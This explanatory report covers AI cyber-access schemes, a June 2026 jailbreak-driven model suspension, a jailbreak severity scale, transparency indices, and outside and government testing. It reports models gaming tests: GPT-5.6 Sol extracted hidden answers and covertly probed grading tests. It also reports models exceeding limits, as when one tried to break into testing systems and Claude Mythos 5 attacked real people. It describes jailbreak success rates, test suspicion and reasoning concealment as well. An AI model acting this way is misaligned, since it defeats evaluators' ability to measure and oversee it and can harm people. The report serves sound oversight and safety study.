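Individuals have to prove their identity with a government document. OpenAI runs these checks through the company Persona and considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key, and existing individual users had until 1 October to comply. Such keys make compromised accounts harder to create and resell, according to an article published by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard for them.

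These checks establish who a user is and protect the account, but they can't establish what the user will do. OpenAI allows members to test only systems they own or have permission to test, but a verified professional could lie about permission. The company therefore also monitors use and requires legal declarations.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as developing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login check.

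| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the automated screening around the model, but this barely changed the result. Almost all of the protection against these requests came from training the model to refuse. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, most of that protection is gone too, so OpenAI depends heavily on choosing the right users and monitoring what they do.

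Leading models were also frequently refusing requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI announced the tiers days after delaying its Astra model, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. It has since released Astra with standard safeguards.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches have become more alike. OpenAI gives Daybreak Blue users its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, with only the standard safeguards. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, and approved organisations need a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic, by contrast, has widened access by extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations and opening applications for its verification programmes.

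OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements of these schemes do not report any confirmed case of an outsider gaining access. This is weak evidence that the checks work, because a company may not notice that someone has borrowed or bought a verified account, or may notice and not disclose it. Vetting users also doesn't address the risk that a model with fewer safeguards could do damage its user never intended. For this reason, OpenAI encourages customers to have an automated reviewer check risky actions before the model carries them out.

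### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability.

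The order used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

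The government feared that people could bypass the safeguards and use Fable 5 for hacking. Its concern was understandable, because only those safeguards prevented the public from having unrestricted use of a model that Anthropic itself had called the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Anthropic complied but objected that this was only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had not received a detailed written explanation.

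Anthropic then tested whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

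This comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the technique could not have produced anything worse, because matching the easy results is little evidence about harder ones. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and badly wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

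On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one. The fix may not have denied attackers much, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reported this increase, but Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for it.

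The suspension also hurt defenders, because Project Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, the version meant for finding and fixing flaws, for at least two weeks. The episode may also discourage disclosure, because companies now know that a report of a fairly minor bypass can take a product off the market worldwide.

### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic argued that the government and the industry needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

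The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores. They can raise the final level if the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the jailbreak scores zero on the first criterion, they stop and assign CJS-0.

| Criterion | What it measures | The June bypass |
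|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, since weaker models gave the same results |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | More than one vulnerability, but apparently only one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Hard to score without knowing how much prompting it took |
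| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Low if those who knew it kept it confidential |

The June bypass would therefore score CJS-0. But Anthropic helped write the scale after the episode, while arguing that the bypass was minor, so the score is not independent support for its position. The score also depends on comparisons that took time. On 12 June the government had to act on an early report or wait, and the scale offers no guidance on what to do before the evidence needed for a score is available.

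Another weakness of the first criterion is that a jailbreak's score could fall only because rival models have become equally dangerous. Anthropic illustrates the criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. The lower score makes sense in that case because people have had years to fix the flaw. Meta's threshold for "unique" help, described above, has the same weakness.

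The scale was still a proposal in November 2026. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a similar rating system. The Forum's support could make a common standard more likely, but governments do not have to accept the industry's rating.

A scale would not by itself make companies act on reports. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he says laboratories listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines and don't guarantee a fix. He says OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

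### Safeguards at other companies

Strong safeguards on one model achieve less if attackers can switch to a similar model that is easier to break. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up in FAR.AI's tests, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

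A serious criminal group could easily afford $300. The result also suggests that weak safeguards are partly a choice, since FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard uses only defences that other developers already run. An attacker would still gain only the capabilities of the broken model, so the danger depends on how far those lag behind the capabilities of the best-protected models.

The security company Gray Swan publishes more recent results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the estimate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November.

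Even low rates like these matter because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 51% of the time at a rate of 1.4%, and about 95% of the time at 5.7%. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may ban the account long before the fiftieth, so monitoring matters even when a model refuses nearly every attempt.

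### How much time a restriction buys

A company can control access to its own model but can't stop others from building an equally capable one. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that models with downloadable weights trail the leaders in cybersecurity by about six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Sebastian Raschka put the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models overall (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026).

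The estimates differ mainly because they measure different abilities. Raschka used Artificial Analysis benchmark scores, which cover a broad range of tasks. A model can catch up on general coding or reasoning while remaining worse at long, complicated attacks. The dates of the estimates may also matter, since one strong release can close months of the gap. Raschka's estimate also leaves out restricted models, so it understates the distance to the most capable model a company has built.

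Epoch AI's figure is more useful for judging a cyber restriction. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models were six to seven months behind it, one with similar hacking ability would have appeared in October or early November. This is only a projection from an average gap, but it suggests that defenders had only months before attackers could run a similar model without a company monitoring its use.

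The restriction lasted only about nine weeks. After 9 June, any remaining head start depended on the safeguards of Fable 5 and of rival models with similar abilities. Google's 13-day restriction on Gemini 4 Carbon covered about 7% of a six-and-a-half-month lag, so almost all of the extra time defenders could gain depends on Carbon's safeguards holding after general release.

Even a head start of several months helps only defenders who install the fixes before it ends. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other firms jointly warned that AI attacks were about to grow in scale (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*).

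## Audits of what companies publish

Most of what outsiders know about a model's dangers and safeguards comes from the company that built it. Several research groups now audit what companies publish. They have found large differences between companies and no steady improvement over time.

### Two indices

Seven experts on AI and its governance graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June from sources such as model cards, research papers and a survey of the companies. The experts gave grades from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their assessments into an overall score, where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

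| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- |
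| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | D- |

Risk assessment covers dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, uplift trials and outside testing. No company scored above a C+ for it, and the top three all scored higher for sharing information than for assessing risk. A company can therefore be fairly open about tests that the experts did not rate highly. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four did worse overall than in winter and only Meta did better.

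The grades depend heavily on the experts' judgement. Each expert could choose how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute kept individual grades confidential. The five companies that answered the institute's survey also took the top five places. Companies that care more about safety may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more evidence to credit. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators, whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, provide no information about a model's test results.

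*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured only openness. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

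The drop in the average score since 2024 overstates how much disclosure declined. In 2025 the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. Those four averaged 21.5. Without them the overall average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point drop. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

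Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% a year earlier. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024 but left the researchers to compile them in 2025.

A high score on this index doesn't show that a company is open about dangerous capabilities. IBM leads in large part because of its disclosures about data and computing power, an area where companies that sell to businesses did far better than the rest. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually report tests of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without this information,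 high test scores are harder to interpret, because a model may score well on questions it has already seen.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the sample, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. This fits the economic models of disclosure described above, in which a company stops publishing once its audience no longer rewards small differences.

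In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, Partnership on AI examined how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release. It described progress as uneven and warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, which cannot earn public trust on its own.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to protect their models' weights and to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety evaluations. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average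 was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, so one that scores zero on weight security may still have protected its weights. The method works better for the promise to publish reports, because a company has not kept that promise if the public can't find a report.

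At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, METR counted frameworks from twelve of the 20 signatories. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name Zhipu, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it, as the institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have done with their pledges to pause.

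The signatories also promised to be open about how they implement their frameworks, except where information would increase risk or is commercially sensitive to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Because each company applies the exception itself, outsiders would struggle to prove that a report with little detail breaks the promise.

### Late and missing reports

Three releases in 2025 became the standard examples of companies failing to report on time.

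| Model | Release | Report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Short model card on 16 April | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | Model card on 20 August | None at launch, though an adviser said xAI had run tests |

Google told the news site TechCrunch that it used experimental releases to gather feedback and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. But the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, so calling it experimental did not change any danger it posed. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

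OpenAI's explanation is stronger, because a model weaker than one the company has already tested probably adds little danger, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 in intelligence. However, the White House commitments covered models that exceeded the frontier, and they gave GPT-4 and other mid-2023 models as examples of that frontier. If those models are the standard, the commitments covered GPT-4.1. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its own best model, a standard that rises whenever the company releases a better one.

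Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. Outsiders therefore knew that results existed, which is when silence should hurt a company most. xAI still waited 42 days to publish a model card, so it probably did not expect customers to punish the delay much.

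In 2026, critics also found gaps in reports from companies that were still publishing them. The dispute over Anthropic's risk discussion for Claude Mythos Preview, described above, was about its lateness. The Future of Life Institute complained that xAI had published no data on automated AI research and that no procedure connected its thresholds to its release decisions. In November, the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argued that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 left out how the model's suspicion of being tested had affected its behaviour, which readers need to know to interpret the results.

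### What a usable report contains

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The six-part standard applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

| Part | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability and threat the test concerns, which scores would rule the danger in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
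| Test construction | How many questions there were, of what type, and how people or software graded them |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the techniques used to bring out its abilities |
| Model performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test and who they were, or why another comparison makes more sense |
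| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, expected progress, time allowed for review, and disagreements |

The invented hacking test from the first section shows how much these details can matter. If the developer reported only that its model solved 48 of 100 tasks, against a threshold of 60, readers would conclude that the model was safely below the threshold. STREAM would require the developer to add that the model had one attempt at each task, a small token budget and basic tools. Readers would then suspect, correctly, that the model could solve more tasks than the result showed.

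The first part of the standard also makes a bad score harder to explain away. If a company states in advance which result would show that a danger is present, outsiders can compare the actual result with that statement. Anthropic did something similar when it said that a model able to replace its researchers would score 85% on its engineering test. The interpretation part covers whether the company registered such conditions before testing, since a threshold chosen afterwards can be made to fit the result.

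Small changes to a test matter too. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of o3, for which OpenAI turned a public multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures into an open-ended one. OpenAI had a good reason, since the new version was harder and more realistic, but readers can't compare its scores with those from the original test unless they know exactly what changed.

Some of these details could help an attacker. The standard allows a company to leave them out if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. Readers would then at least know that someone with no product to sell had seen the missing material.

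STREAM assesses how a test is reported and not how good it is, so a company could describe a poor test perfectly. Most published results in the wider field still omit basic details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that 96.5% of the model and benchmark measurements lacked at least one setting that others would need to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a measurement, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

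Other parties had rarely checked the numbers. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. These figures show that a single score from one source is a weak basis for a release decision. Most of the benchmarks measure general ability, though, so the figures don't show how often reports of dangerous-capability evaluations have the same faults.

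### Results with and without safeguards

One of the details in STREAM is whether safeguards were on during a test, which can reverse the meaning of a score. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed what companies had published about their 2024 models. OpenAI gave results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version for dangerous knowledge but did not say how often that version still refused, and it gave no results with safeguards. Google reported only on the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. Meta's public account of its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 was a single sentence saying that it had not detected a meaningful benefit to attackers.

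Bowen and colleagues argue that a company needs both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation test results to choose the right response. If a model is dangerous but reliably refuses, the company can offer it through a monitored service while guarding the weights. If the model is harmless but does not refuse reliably, releasing it may be safe, but the company should fix its safeguards before it builds a more capable model.

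They demonstrated this on four models using a public set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions test knowledge relevant to weapons but are mild enough that models almost never refuse them, so the researchers could estimate each model's underlying ability without a version that lacked safeguards. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

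| Model | Chemistry score | Complied with dangerous requests | Implication if 60% is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Offer it only with safeguards and protect the weights |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Perhaps safe even with downloadable weights |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Perhaps safe even with downloadable weights |

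o1 would look as worrying as GPT-4o in a report that gave only the chemistry scores, and as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro in one that gave only the refusals. The implications also depend on the highest acceptable score. If that were 80%, all four models might be suitable for release, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would be a reason for concern about its successors.

As Bowen and colleagues say, the experiment is an illustration and not a safety assessment. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish GPT-4o from the other three models but not to rank those three. The researchers also made plain requests without jailbreaks, so a determined attacker would have got the models to comply more often.

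One objection is that a company that can show a model lacks a dangerous ability doesn't need to show that the model would refuse to use it. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing the refusals now reveals whether they will work when a later model does have the ability. Another objection is that a version built without refusals would be worth stealing. They accept this risk but think tight security can manage it. For results too sensitive to publish, they recommend that companies at least say whether a model crossed a threshold and give the full details to a government institute.

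### What outside evaluators add

External evaluators can check a company's claims and look for dangers it has missed. How much they find depends on the access the company gives them. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that companies and evaluators can describe it in the same terms.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions, read answers and reasoning, and use versions without refusals or classifiers | Basic facts about training data and the company's tests, plus details of the safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
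| 2 | Also retrain the model on the evaluator's own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also a detailed description of how the company ran its tests | Significant jumps in ability |
| 3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | Also full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data | The largest jumps, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

Evaluators can detect rare behaviour more easily when they can see a model's output probabilities. If a model has a 3% chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer, an evaluator who asks the question 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing that answer (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). With second-level access, the evaluator can read the 3% directly. Retraining can also bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

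Giving evaluators more access increases the risk of leaks. Evaluators could work out details of a model's design from its output probabilities, and a leaked list of safeguard weaknesses would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, access logs and secure reading rooms. They think frontier developers could provide the second level of access now. No outside evaluator appears to have had third-level access to a model whose weights are not public.

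Time is often the tighter limit. Charnock and colleagues expect at least 20 working days at the first two levels and more at the third, in line with the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. METR had ten days with Claude Opus 5.5, which was longer but still half the minimum. In a week or two, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

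An evaluation can also be out of date by the time it appears. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September, and a later METR report calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". METR thought the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It based this on API access and some information from Anthropic, and referred readers to its more recent assessment of research at Anthropic, for which it had seen far more internal material.

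### How cheating changed a result

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows the value of an outside evaluator and the limits of its position. METR measures a model's "time horizon" on software tasks by estimating how long each task would take a skilled person and finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

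METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts to cheat.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
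|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 20%, so its time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is above 16 hours. Leaving out the six attempts gives a rate of 50% and a horizon of 16 hours, but based on only four results. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

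None of these ways of scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that copies a hidden answer has not shown that it can do the work, but it might have succeeded honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Finding the hidden answer is also a skill, and a worrying one in a model with access to real computer systems. By comparison, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

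METR, an outside evaluator, said none of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text. METR said it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic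 could also review and edit METR's summaries on Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

The published result included information that was awkward for OpenAI, which is some evidence that the arrangement worked. If OpenAI had published only the 11.3 hours, readers would have had no reason to suspect that scoring the same attempts another way gave a figure more than 20 times as high.

Models also cheat in capability tests run by UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute. The institute uses an automated monitor to look for cheating and says the monitor may miss some cases. In one cyber test, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. It did no damage.

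### When models suspect a test

Evaluators need a model to behave in tests as it would in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by giving it an opportunity to deceive someone.

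A clean test result could mean little if a model often suspects that it is being tested. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and that a convincing test would expose such a model 90% of the time. A clean result would lower the chance to about 1%. Now suppose that a badly behaved model suspects a test in 96% of cases and always behaves well when it does. The test would expose it only 3.6% of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance from 10% to 9.7%.

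That is the worst case. A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave exactly as it otherwise would, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. The 96% figure measures only suspicion, not its effect on behaviour.

Anthropic has looked for such effects. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge then scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it had made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema notes that Anthropic did not estimate whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers don't know how far to discount the good results in the rest of the card.

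*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a test run by UK AISI, tried to attack real people outside the test. In replays, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

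A model that suspected it was being tested could also distort capability tests by deliberately doing badly to avoid restrictions. Evaluators who see only its answers would struggle to tell this from a lack of ability. Charnock and colleagues note that access to a model's internal activity may help reveal it, which is one of the main arguments for their third level. Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable alternative. UK AISI found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

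METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated so openly. Because OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behavior, METR thought the company would probably also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them. To tell whether the faults were gone or hidden, evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests do not provide.

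## Government testing before release

Government evaluators have advantages that a non-profit such as METR lacks, including secret knowledge of how hostile states attack computer networks. A government can also respond to an adverse finding by restricting the model or privately warning the organisations most at risk. In Ding's model, a confidential channel also led laboratories to report more dangers. However, outsiders may see only the resulting decision. Since June 2026, the US government has made such decisions under unpublished rules.

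### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023 and reported a total of more than 30 by December 2025. It tests whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and it tries to break their safeguards. It has no power to stop a release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* corrected a New York Times report that Britain had an approval system, saying that developers submit models voluntarily because they find the tests useful. The institute may find weaknesses that other outsiders miss, as when it made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 after others had failed to find one.

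The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested the biology, cyberattack and software development capabilities of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published a technical report on each. American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most attempts. The Claude report appeared four weeks after the model went on sale, and Anthropic continued to sell the model after the report was published.

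CAISI has also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could download without anyone's agreement. Neither institute publishes a full report on every model it tests. The public often has to rely on the developer's system card for a summary of government testers' findings, and the developer decides how much to include. The British institute does publish some awkward results itself, such as its account of Claude Mythos 5 attacking real people during one of the institute's tests.

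### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump created a second route for government testing on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to set it up. The process has these steps:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and sets a threshold on it.
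2. A developer can ask whether a model still in development reaches the threshold. If it does, the government designates it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days end with the release to partners, not to the public. For example, a developer planning to give partners a model on 1 October might give it to the government on 1 September. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might get the model later in October or not until December. It also doesn't list the safeguards a covered model must have or say what would end the partner stage. Under a company framework, an adverse finding leads to specified protections, but under the order it only limits who gets the model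 first.

The benchmark covers only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a virus but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, even if its developer had placed it in a high-risk tier for biology.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the designation after consulting other officials. NIST, which houses CAISI, is consulted on the design of the process, but the order does not name it among those consulted on individual models. The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this leaves the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), warns that developers can do little to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order does not define the standard. A developer that has not seen the threshold also can't test its own model against it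 in advance.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the president could not have imposed such a requirement without a law authorising it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But the clause does not limit the government's other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

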